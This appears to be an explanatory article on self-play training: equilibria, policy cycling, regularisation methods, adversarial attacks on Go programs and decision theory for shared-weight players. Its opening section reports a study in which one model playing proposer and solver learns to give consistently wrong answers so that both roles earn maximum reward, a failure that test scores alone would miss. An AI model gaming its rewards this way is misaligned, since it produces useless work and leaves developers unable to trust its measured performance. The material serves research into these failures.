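In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which a bad habit can increase the rewards of both roles. One model proposes short Python programs and, under a different prompt, predicts their output. In some runs, each of the solver's 16 answers is rewarded according to the share of answers that match it, instead of for being correct. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy.

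Suppose the correct output is 12. The reward formulas give:

| Solver's answers | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the network always gives the same wrong answer, it receives the maximum reward in both roles, because the solver is perfectly consistent and the proposer appears to have found a very hard problem.

Pu and colleagues varied the rewards and tested a *gate*, a filter that admits a program to the training data only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language that always gives an unambiguous output. The proposer's accuracy measure used either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The last two columns show the solver's accuracy on separate test problems.

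| Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| True output | Correctness | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | Correctness | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Proposer's claim | Correctness | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
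| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Every run with the gate improved on the original model, but every Python run without it collapsed. In the ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement, the solver's answers became almost perfectly consistent and almost always wrong within about 200 steps. The ungated Python runs that rewarded correctness failed because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output could differ between executions, which made the answer key unreliable. The artificial language has no such programs, and solvers trained on it with the correctness reward stayed close to their original accuracy even without the gate.

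Giving the proposer access to the true output didn't prevent the collapse. When the solver's reward depended on agreement and the gate was off, this access sped up the collapse. Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer with this access writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer, whether or not it is correct.

In another experiment, the solver was rewarded for agreeing with the proposer's claimed answers, and the gate let through some programs that failed its test. When 5% of the failing programs got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on similar test problems collapsed only when 40% got through, so a developer who watched only the test score would have missed the wider gap at 5%.

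Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data affects stability more than the choice of reward does. Their Python results support this, but in the artificial language, a reward for correctness was enough to prevent collapse. The gate also doesn't remove the incentive to be consistently wrong, since a valid program can still earn a reward for both roles if the solver always gives the same wrong answer. The gate may work because the model's most common answer to a well-defined problem is often correct, so rewarding agreement also tends to reward accuracy.

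All of these runs used one model for both roles, so they don't show whether sharing weights made the collapse more likely. Two separate networks with the same rewards would have the same incentive, because a consistently wrong solver would still earn full reward for itself and the proposer.

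## What does a policy trained against itself become good at?

At best, self-play in a zero-sum game produces a Nash equilibrium policy, which gives each side the highest average return that side can guarantee. Training often falls short. The latest policy may circle the equilibrium without reaching it, and a program that beats the best human players may still lose almost every game to an opponent trained to beat it.

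### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem*, that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a value V. Player 1 has a policy that averages at least V against any opponent, and player 2 has a policy that keeps player 1's average at V or below.

Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, write the condition for two policies x* and y* to be an equilibrium as a pair of inequalities:

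max over x of xᵀAy* ≤ x*ᵀAy* ≤ min over y of x*ᵀAy

As before, xᵀAy is player 1's average return. The left inequality means player 1 can't gain by switching from x*, and the right one means player 2 can't lower player 1's return by switching from y*.

In the lopsided version of matching pennies, the matcher loses 2 instead of 1 when it shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails. A matcher who plays heads 40% of the time gets the same average return against either choice:

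- against heads: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2
- against tails: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2

The mismatcher can likewise guarantee itself an average of +0.2 by playing heads 60% of the time. A network that receives its role as input can learn both policies, so one set of weights can give both sides their best guarantee. Although the two sides' rewards are strictly opposed, the network can raise its guarantee as the matcher, meaning the lowest average it can get, without lowering its guarantee as the mismatcher.

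But a guarantee may be of little use. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) studies a small version of Hex in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board without seeing the other's moves. The first player always wins at equilibrium, so the best payoff the second player can guarantee is −1, the payoff for losing, which any policy guarantees.

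For games with two roles, Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as the average return of a best-responding opponent that plays each role half the time. If π₁ and π₂ are the policies for the two roles and J is player 1's return, this is

exploitability = ½ × [max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′)]

When it is zero, no opponent can do better than break even over the two roles.

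An equilibrium policy need not take advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it averages 0 a round against a player who always plays rock, while paper would earn 1. Lazarsfeld and colleagues state as a general rule that every option earns zero against the equilibrium policy of a symmetric zero-sum game (Ax* = 0). The rule holds for the games they study, which have equilibria that use every option, but not for all symmetric zero-sum games. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, "forfeit", that lost to the other three, the equilibrium policy would never forfeit and would beat a player who did.

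An equilibrium policy punishes plainly bad moves, but it may not punish a predictable choice among reasonable ones. Rudolph and colleagues observe that a policy with low exploitability tends to win reliably in complex games. This is probably because such games offer many opportunities for bad moves. Balduzzi and colleagues prefer to train a population of policies, which could supply both a safe mixture and the best counter to a particular opponent.

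### Why the latest policy can miss the equilibrium

Self-play makes each new policy better against the one before it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this leads to overall improvement only if a policy that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. That isn't true in rock-paper-scissors, where a player can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating the previous version every time.

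The game with two numbers, in which one player tries to make xy small and the other tries to make it large, shows how gradient steps go wrong. Its equilibrium is x = y = 0. With a step size of η, the updates are

x ← x − ηy

y ← y + ηx

and the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore moves the players further away. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% a step, so after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large.

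Probabilities can't grow without limit, so in rock-paper-scissors the policy instead eventually swings between almost pure rock, paper and scissors. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) ran plain self-play on this game for 5,000 steps. The final policies had an exploitability (the sum of both players' possible gains) of 1.999 out of a maximum of 2, so they were about as easy to beat as players who never vary their choice.

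Rudolph and colleagues associate this problem with *imperfect-information games*, in which players move simultaneously or know different things. To play these games well, players often need to randomize their moves, which some reinforcement learning methods can't learn to do. Chess and Go always have an equilibrium without randomness, because both players see the whole board and take turns, but it may still be very hard to find.

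### Averaging over past policies

*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, avoids the problem by responding to the average of all past play instead of only the latest policy. In the symmetric version, both copies choose the same option each round, the one that would have earned the most against all earlier choices. If they start with rock and break ties by switching to the other tied option, the sequence begins with rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times.

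| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1/9 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1/12 |

The choices keep cycling, but their average approaches the equilibrium. An opponent who knew the choice in any single round could win that round, but one who knew only the averages after 12 rounds could gain just one twelfth of a point per round.

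Lazarsfeld and colleagues measure this with *regret*, the amount by which a player's total return falls short of what the best single option would have earned. In a symmetric game, two identical copies average zero against each other, so a copy's regret is what the best option would have earned. Dividing it by the number of rounds gives the exploitability of the average policy, shown in the last column above.

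One result covers games that extend rock-paper-scissors to any number of options, with stakes that can differ between pairs. Both players start with the same strategy and use the same learning method, much like self-play with shared weights. Under fictitious play, with any rule for settling ties, regret after T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the exploitability of the average strategy falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The same kind of limit holds for gradient descent from almost any shared starting point if the step size is constant and sufficiently large, whereas textbooks advise using small steps or shrinking them over time.

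Playing the average of many past policies is awkward with large networks, because the program has to store them, draw one at random before each game and use it until the game ends. Fictitious play also needs a best response at every step, which in a game such as StarCraft II means solving an entire reinforcement learning problem each time. Most self-play programs keep only the latest network instead.

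### Pulling the policy towards a reference

Another remedy is to change the update so that the latest policy itself settles down. *Regularisation* here means adding a pull towards some reference policy. In the game with two numbers, a pull of strength α towards zero gives the updates

x ← x − η(y + αx)

y ← y + η(x − αy)

Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − ηα)² + η². With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, this is about 0.97, so the players' strategies spiral in towards the equilibrium.

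*Magnetic mirror descent*, a method that Rudolph and colleagues use as their model, combines such a pull with a limit on the size of each step. The new policy is the one that maximises

average value of its moves − α × KL(new, reference) − (1/η) × KL(new, current)

where KL measures how much two policies differ. If the reference policy is fixed, training settles where this pull balances the pull of the game, which usually isn't quite the equilibrium. A moving reference avoids this bias. R-NaD, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, periodically replaces the reference with a snapshot of the current policy. Savcı's GARIP uses a running average of past policies instead. After each game-driven step, it moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way towards that average.

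Savcı compared these methods on games given as payoff tables. In one set, each player had ten options and the payoffs were random. Exploitability after 5,000 steps, again adding both players' gains, was:

| Method | Reference | Rock-paper-scissors | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 1.999 | 2.522 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Fixed | 0.0000 | 0.1207 |
| R-NaD | Periodic snapshot | 0.0012 | 0.0944 |
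| GARIP | Running average | 0.0003 | 0.0028 |

The fixed reference probably did so well in rock-paper-scissors because it gives every option the same probability, which is already the equilibrium there. These results also come from default settings, and Savcı found that GARIP and R-NaD perform about equally well when both use their best settings.

A moving reference can do harm if it lags too far behind, because it pulls the policy back towards outdated play. A snapshot's lag grows until it is replaced, so its average lag is half its maximum, whereas a running average with a fixed rate has a constant lag. In a simple video game, Savcı compared R-NaD, which uses snapshots, with GARIP, which uses a running average, at the same average lag. A newly trained opponent could exploit the final policy in 10 of 40 R-NaD runs and none of 40 GARIP runs. But over all the settings tested, the failure rates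 were 32% for R-NaD and 25% for GARIP, a difference that could be due to chance.

GARIP has limits even in small games. Savcı proves that it converges from starting points near the equilibrium, but a strong pull in a large game can leave the policy stuck well short of it.

### A game in which plain self-play was hardest to exploit

Savcı also tried the methods on four board games, with one network playing both colours, then froze the trained network and trained a new opponent to beat it. The table lists the new opponent's win rate, so lower numbers mean a more robust policy.

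| Game | Plain self-play | GARIP | R-NaD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Othello | 94% | 55% | 67% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 43% | 52% |
| Hex | 93% | 92% | 89% |

In Animal Shogi, a small version of Japanese chess on a three-by-four board, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit. It also beat GARIP by 59% to 40% in direct games and R-NaD by 67% to 32%. Savcı's explanation is that self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so regularisation only holds it back. During training, the new opponent's win rate against plain self-play fell from 52% to 35% and then 28%. In Connect Four, it fell only from 90% to 82%.

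This explanation is plausible, but it rests heavily on one game. A flat curve doesn't prove that a policy is cycling, because a policy that learns slowly would produce the same curve. Savcı attributes the Hex results to this kind of weakness in the learning method, which uses no search. The new opponents also had only 400 training updates, so a better-trained one might win far more than 25% of Animal Shogi games.

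Ordinary reinforcement learning methods often already include some regularisation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI Five used, limits the size of each update, and programmers usually add an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability over many moves. This bonus acts much like a pull towards a uniform reference policy.

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that such methods had a bad reputation in imperfect-information games because researchers had tuned them badly, often with too small an entropy bonus. They compared three of them, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, with four specialised methods based on fictitious play and related ideas. The games were Liar's Dice and versions of noughts and crosses and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small enough that researchers can calculate exploitability exactly, yet they contain millions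 of distinct situations a player can face.

Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for every combination of method and game, then retrained the best five from ten new random starts. In about 7,000 training runs, none of the specialised methods outperformed the general ones. R-NaD and the method based on fictitious play sometimes matched them, and the other two mostly did badly.

The comparison covers only five games, four of them similar, and one version of each specialised method. All runs stopped after 10 million steps, although exploitability was still falling in preliminary tests. The comparison still shows that an ordinary method can work even when the two sides' rewards are strictly opposed. Self-play can come close to equilibrium without a large population of opponents if the policy's play is random enough.

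### AlphaStar's memory of past opponents

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents for AlphaStar, which plays a much larger game. They used a simplified setting with one map, one race and no exploiters. They measured strength by Elo rating against a set of test opponents, and also recorded the policy's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

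| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally often | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with harder ones more often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current policy, half harder past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the best mixture, which led by 21 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 52% of games. But on average, the self-play policy lost more than half its games against its most difficult predecessor, while the mixed policy won 71% against its own. Training only against past versions kept the policy from forgetting how to beat them, but made it much weaker.

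Elo compresses results against many opponents into one number, so a policy can have a high rating and still lose to a particular opponent. Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million cycles among the Protoss players in the full league that included at least one exploiter. In each cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all at least 70% of the time. They found only about 200 such cycles among main agents alone. The main agents mostly improved steadily, while the exploiters kept finding strategies that beat some opponents and lost to others.

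AlphaStar played its test games against humans online under anonymous accounts. Opponents could not knowingly study it over many games, so the tests did not measure how easily someone could exploit it.

### Human opponents in Dota 2 and Generals.io

In April 2019, after OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, OpenAI let anyone play against it online for four days. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games to 29 teams.

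In 3,140 of the 7,215 wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes immediately after choosing its heroes. Most of these teams were probably losing, but some may have left for technical or personal reasons. Excluding the abandoned games makes little difference to the overall result, since OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the remaining 4,117, or 99.0%.

OpenAI also trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its training system. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five and eventually won more than 98% of their games, although it wasn't trained specifically to exploit OpenAI Five. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, Rerun gained an average of at least 0.96 a game. OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore close to the maximum of 1, even though hardly any human team could beat it.

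A more recent program comes closer to the simplest form of self-play. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players build armies on a grid, see only the area around their own territory and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to play both sides, always with its current weights. The winner got +1 and the loser −1, and every update used both players' moves. The network did not imitate human games or get rewards for intermediate goals. The main training run took seven days on four GPUs.

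This program was first in all ten weekly standings during its two months on the public ranking. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%). Its record against the two highest-rated humans was 189 wins to 67 and 32 wins to 18. The first of them had 256 games in which to adapt to the program, but its 67 losses don't by themselves show a weakness. Both players have to guess what they can't see, so even an excellent player will lose some games.

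Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights. After the early stages of training, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint tested, by a mean of 65 Elo points, or about a 59% chance of winning. The results on fictitious play don't guarantee that this will help, because averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies. The researchers suggest that the average smooths out abrupt changes and retains ways to handle opponents that the current network no longer meets.

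Developers of an earlier program for the same game reported that self-play with only a win-or-loss reward led to an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy, so they added rewards for progress during the game. Straka and colleagues succeeded without such rewards, using more training. This suggests that self-play with only a win-or-loss reward can produce a weak policy or a very strong one, depending on the amount of training and the implementation.

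### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. KataGo was using 4,096 search simulations per move, while 64 are enough for superhuman play in later versions. It lost these games even though Go seems a favourable game for self-play, since both players see the whole board and the best programs are far stronger than humans.

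The researchers trained this opponent, or *adversary*, against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched for a move, it used its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights.

The adversary learned to make KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo badly misjudges whether such rings are safe. The adversary itself is poor at Go. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors.

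KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with such rings. A version from May 2023 won all 400 games against the original adversary when it used 600 simulations per move. But the researchers then trained the adversary further, and it learned to win again with a ring in a different part of the board.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, with attackers as the opponents in 18% of KataGo's games. The other was to train a new program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can compare distant areas of the board directly. KataGo normally uses a convolutional network, which builds its analysis from small neighbouring areas and might therefore overlook a large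 ring.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Different adversaries produced these results, so the rows don't measure the effect of search alone. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence won 4% when the defended program used 4,096 simulations. But that adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim.

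Nearly all the successful attacks used some kind of ring. The exception, with a 91% win rate, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. A human expert could copy several of the ring attacks, so those attacks don't depend on calculations only a computer can perform.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause, because little pushes a network to explore unfamiliar situations when its only opponent is identical to it. If both copies wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither will try to capture it, and no result will correct the mistake. Similarly, two copies that always play rock in rock-paper-scissors never discover that paper beats rock.

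This can't be the whole explanation. The nine-round defence gave KataGo many games in which rings decided the result, and it learned to beat the attackers it had met. It still failed against slightly different rings that humans find no harder to handle. The network apparently learned particular shapes instead of the general rule, which may be a weakness of deep learning and not only of self-play. Tseng and colleagues didn't train a comparable Go program without self-play, so their experiments can't separate the two causes. They propose training against a varied population or using the method behind DeepNash.

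### How similar must the opponent be?

OpenAI Five and the Generals.io program learned without human games and still beat nearly all the humans they met. A policy trained against itself can therefore play well against opponents that learned in a completely different way. How an opponent learned seems to matter less than whether it leads the game into situations that resemble those in training. People who try to win by ordinary good play mostly produce such situations, especially if self-play has covered a wide range of strategies. The Go adversary learned to lead the game into situations unlike those in training.

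There is strong evidence that a policy trained against itself serves the side it plays, in the sense of winning often against the people who usually play the game. But KataGo and OpenAI Five did not provide the minimax guarantee, because each lost almost every game to some opponent. Such an opponent doesn't have to be strange, since OpenAI Five lost to Rerun, a program with the same rewards and general design but better training.

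Neither weakness would appear in the score of self-play games. KataGo misjudges rings whether it plays Black or White, and the mistake hurts a side only when its opponent doesn't share it.

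## What does decision theory say about one player on both sides?

We can describe a network that plays both sides as a single player who writes down one rule before the game and follows it at every turn, for both X and O. The copy of this player that moves for O has no memory of what the copy that moves for X was doing. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*, meaning that a player cannot remember, or cannot tell, which of several decision points it is at. Their work on it helps explain the assumptions behind the full gradient and the one-sided gradient.

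### Many copies as one forgetful player

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, argue that this model suits AI systems better than people, because people forget haphazardly while a program's designer knows exactly what information each running instance has. If many users run the same program, it can be useful to treat the instances as one agent that lacks in one instance the information it has in another.

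Such an agent sometimes has to randomise. One example is a recommendation program running on many phones that have no contact with each other for a day. The phones should try out different content to learn what people like, but a rule without randomness would make them all show the same thing.

*Absentmindedness* is the special case in which a player can face the same decision point twice in one game without being able to tell the two occasions apart. By this definition, a network that plays both sides of rock-paper-scissors is absentminded, because it chooses twice from identical inputs. In noughts and crosses it is only forgetful, because no position occurs twice in a game.

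### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver in a bar plans the trip home. The road has two exits that look the same, and at the second the driver won't remember having passed the first. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1).

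The plan has to be the same for both exits. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of ending at the motel is p², so the average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25, which also beats both plans without randomness. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising at each decision can beat every fixed plan only if the player is absent-minded.

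### The dispute about what to do on the road

Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3 and now sees an exit. Every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second, so three in five of the exits the driver sees are first exits. If the driver now reconsiders p for the rest of the trip, the expected payoff seems to be

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

The second bracket is the payoff from the second exit onwards. The whole expression has its maximum of 1.8 at p = 1/3, while the original plan gives 1.6. The driver therefore seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. A driver who used p = 1/3 at both exits would average only 1.

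Changing p also changes how often the driver reaches the second exit, which changes the beliefs that justified the new p. Under this reasoning, 4/9 is the only probability of continuing that the driver would not want to change. That policy averages about 1.19, which is still worse than 4/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein quote their main argument in a reply to critics: at one intersection, the driver can determine the action only there. The driver should therefore take the behaviour at the other exit as given. If that behaviour is to continue with probability 2/3, the two options compare as follows:

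- Leaving now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- Continuing now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Neither option is better, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein included this approach in their original paper and proved that the best plan always passes its test. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion piece by Aumann and colleagues, repeats that the best decision at the planning stage is also optimal on the road. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that the driver only seems to be at risk of abandoning the plan.

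Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, are not persuaded that this is the only correct approach. They ask why a driver should believe he will change his mind only once when he may face exactly the same situation again. They find it plausible in some cases that the change happens only once and in others that it recurs, but they think neither assumption is valid in all cases.

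However, the calculation that gives 1/3 puts too much weight on the second exit. It counts a trip past both exits twice, once for each exit, while also assuming that a decision at the first exit settles what happens at the second. Aumann and colleagues avoid this by crediting each decision only with its own effect.

The dispute matters less for a trained network than for a person, because the weights don't change during a game and no copy can revise the rule partway through. Training sets the rule in advance and every copy follows it, much as all the staff of an organisation follow the same standing instructions. Piccione and Rubinstein attribute this interpretation of imperfect recall to Isbell (1957).

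Another response to the paradox corresponds to using separate weights. Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, each equally likely to face the first exit and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If both use the same policy, the only equilibrium is again to continue with probability 2/3. But they can also settle on different policies, with one always leaving and the other always continuing. They then get home whenever the agent who continues faces the first exit, so their average payoff is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a single driver can't achieve this.

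A shared network could achieve it with an extra input labeling the player "agent A" or "agent B", even if the label gives no information about which exit comes first.

### Causal and evidential reasoning

The two ways of thinking about the driver's choice correspond to two theories of rational decision. In *causal decision theory*, an agent evaluates an action by its effects, while in *evidential decision theory*, an agent evaluates it by what they should expect on learning that they have taken it.

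The theories usually agree. They differ in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a small sum on the table. Taking the small sum can't change what is in the box, but it is evidence that the box is empty. The LessWrong entry *absent minded driver dilemma* treats the driver's problem as similar, but without a predictor. The driver's two decisions are correlated only because the driver's memory is imperfect.

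Tewolde and colleagues distinguish causal from evidential reasoning by what a player assumes when it considers departing from its rule at a decision point. A player who reasons causally assumes that it still follows the old rule on every other visit to that point, while one who reasons evidentially assumes that it makes the same change on every visit. Both assume that their behaviour at other decision points, where they have different information, stays the same.

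Each theory needs suitable beliefs about where the player is. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which a fair coin decides whether the player makes one stop or two identical stops. Suppose the player always believes that the chance of being on the one-stop route is 1/2, and at each stop can accept a bet that wins $1.10 on that route and loses $1 on the other. Each bet looks favourable under that belief, so the player accepts it at every stop. The player therefore loses twice on the two-stop route, and the average result is 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2 = −$0.45.

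Two combinations avoid this mistake. A causal reasoner can refuse the bet by counting stops, which makes the chance of being on the one-stop route 1/3. An evidential reasoner can keep the chance at 1/2 and still refuse, because it recognises that accepting once means accepting at every stop. For each combination, Tewolde and colleagues define an equilibrium as a rule that the player would not want to depart from at any decision point it reaches.

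The best plan in advance is provably always an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one. But a causal equilibrium need not be an evidential one. In a version of the driver problem from *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the payoff is 6 for passing two exits and leaving at the third, and 0 otherwise. Always taking the exit is a causal equilibrium, because a driver who continues just once will leave at the second exit and still get 0. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because tossing a coin at every exit would earn 0.75 on average.

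### What the gradient has to do with it

The 2023 paper also connects these ideas to training. Let U be the player's average payoff. The slope of U as one option becomes more probable is

slope = (average number of visits to the decision point) × (causal payoff of the option)

This holds for the driver. With the best plan, the driver sees 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 exits per trip on average, and either option is worth 8/5, so both slopes are 5/3 × 8/5 = 8/3. Making one option more probable makes the other less probable by the same amount, so a small step in either direction doesn't change the average payoff.

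This result holds even though changing p changes the driver's behaviour at both exits, as in evidential reasoning. For a small change, the total effect is approximately the sum of the separate effects at each exit. The extra effect of changing both at once is much smaller and doesn't appear in the slope.

Causal equilibria are therefore exactly the rules at which following the gradient brings no improvement. Gradient methods can find these rules, but they can also get stuck at bad ones. In the three-exit problem, the average payoff is 6p²(1 − p), whose slope is zero at p = 0, where the driver always leaves. A program that followed the gradient from there would never learn to continue.

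The theorem concerns a player with one payoff, but two copies in self-play can have different rewards. As long as every copy counts the same payoff, causal and evidential reasoning lead to the same small changes. The full gradient and the one-sided gradient can therefore differ only when the calculation includes only one copy's reward.

### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a symmetric game that is not zero-sum. Each player either cooperates or defects, and Aghajohari and colleagues use these payoffs:

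| Player's choice | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the opponent does, but two players who both defect get −2 each, while two who cooperate get −1 each. If the player cooperates with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the player's average return is

J(p, q) = 2q − p − 2

One player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. With q fixed, the slope of the first player's payoff in p is −1, so the one-sided gradient points towards defection. If both players are copies of one network, then q = p and each gets p − 2. The slope is now +1, so the full gradient points towards cooperation.

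The one-sided gradient can naturally be read as causal reasoning, because it treats the other copy's behaviour as fixed. The full gradient can be read as evidential reasoning, because it treats any change in one copy as a change in both. These readings extend the work on imperfect recall. They describe only how the update is calculated, and a network trained with either gradient need not reason in any particular way about its copies.

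The readings also don't specify whose reward counts. If only one copy cooperates more, its return falls at a rate of 1 and the other copy's rises at a rate of 2, so their total rises at a rate of 1. A causal reasoner who cared about both copies equally would therefore follow the same gradient as an evidential reasoner who cared about only one. This is true of all symmetric games, because a change by either copy has the same effect on the other's return. Aghajohari and colleagues used the same equivalence to show that training on one return with the full gradient amounts to sharing the rewards.

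One-sided training makes both copies worse off here, even though each step would raise a player's return if the opponent stayed fixed. Suppose both copies cooperate half the time, so that each gets −1.5. If one player lowers p to 0.4 while the opponent stays at 0.5, that player's return rises to −1.4. But the opponent has the same weights and also changes to 0.4, so both get −1.6. In rock-paper-scissors, the gain disappears when both copies change, but neither ends up worse off.

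### What the full gradient changed in practice

Aghajohari and colleagues tested what self-play with the full gradient adds to their method, Best Response Shaping. Its main component trains an agent against an opponent that approximates a best response to the agent. This is meant to teach the agent to retaliate, so that the opponent does best by cooperating.

The researchers ran the method with and without self-play on a prisoner's dilemma repeated six times. With self-play, the agents learned *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Without self-play, they learned to defect in the first round and copy after that. Defecting first gains a little against a best-responding opponent, which cooperates despite the initial defection. But two copies of this agent would keep copying each other's defections, and each would get −12 over six rounds,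 compared with −6 for each of two tit-for-tat players.

The results were similar in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a small grid and taking the other player's coins counts as defection. Agents trained with the full method scored 0.33 against their own copies, close to the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators get. Agents trained without self-play did not cooperate with their copies, and they exploited an opponent that always cooperated.

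These experiments show that the full gradient can make copies cooperate, at least in two small games with three to ten training runs per version. They don't directly compare it with one-sided self-play, because the agents without self-play still trained against the best-responding opponent. Evidence about the one-sided gradient comes from earlier work that Aghajohari and colleagues cite, in which two agents that each followed the gradient of their own return learned to always defect.

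### The same choice in a zero-sum game

The table compares how fast the reward changes in the two games as the policy shifts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the policy shifts toward cooperation. In rock-paper-scissors, it starts as the earlier policy, which plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, and probability moves from scissors to paper.

| Who changes | Whose reward counts | Prisoner's dilemma | Rock-paper-scissors |
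|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | Its own | −1 | +0.5 |
| One copy | Both copies' | +1 | 0 |
| Both copies | One copy's | +1 | 0 |
| Both copies | Both copies' | +2 | 0 |

In a symmetric zero-sum game, only the first row can be nonzero. The second row is zero because one copy's gain is the other's loss, and the last two are zero because the full gradient vanishes. An evidential reasoner that expects its copy to match every change it makes has no reason to prefer paper to scissors, or even to prefer the equilibrium policy to always playing rock.

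If the shared policy is treated as one rational player, that player can't use total reward to choose between rules in advance, because the total is always zero. To find one move better than another, it has to judge them from one side's position and hold the other side's behaviour fixed, even though the same rule controls both. Self-play does this at every update.

The player can also compare rules in advance by their exploitability, but this requires an opponent that uses a different rule, and two identical copies always use the same one.

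### Tossing a coin for sides

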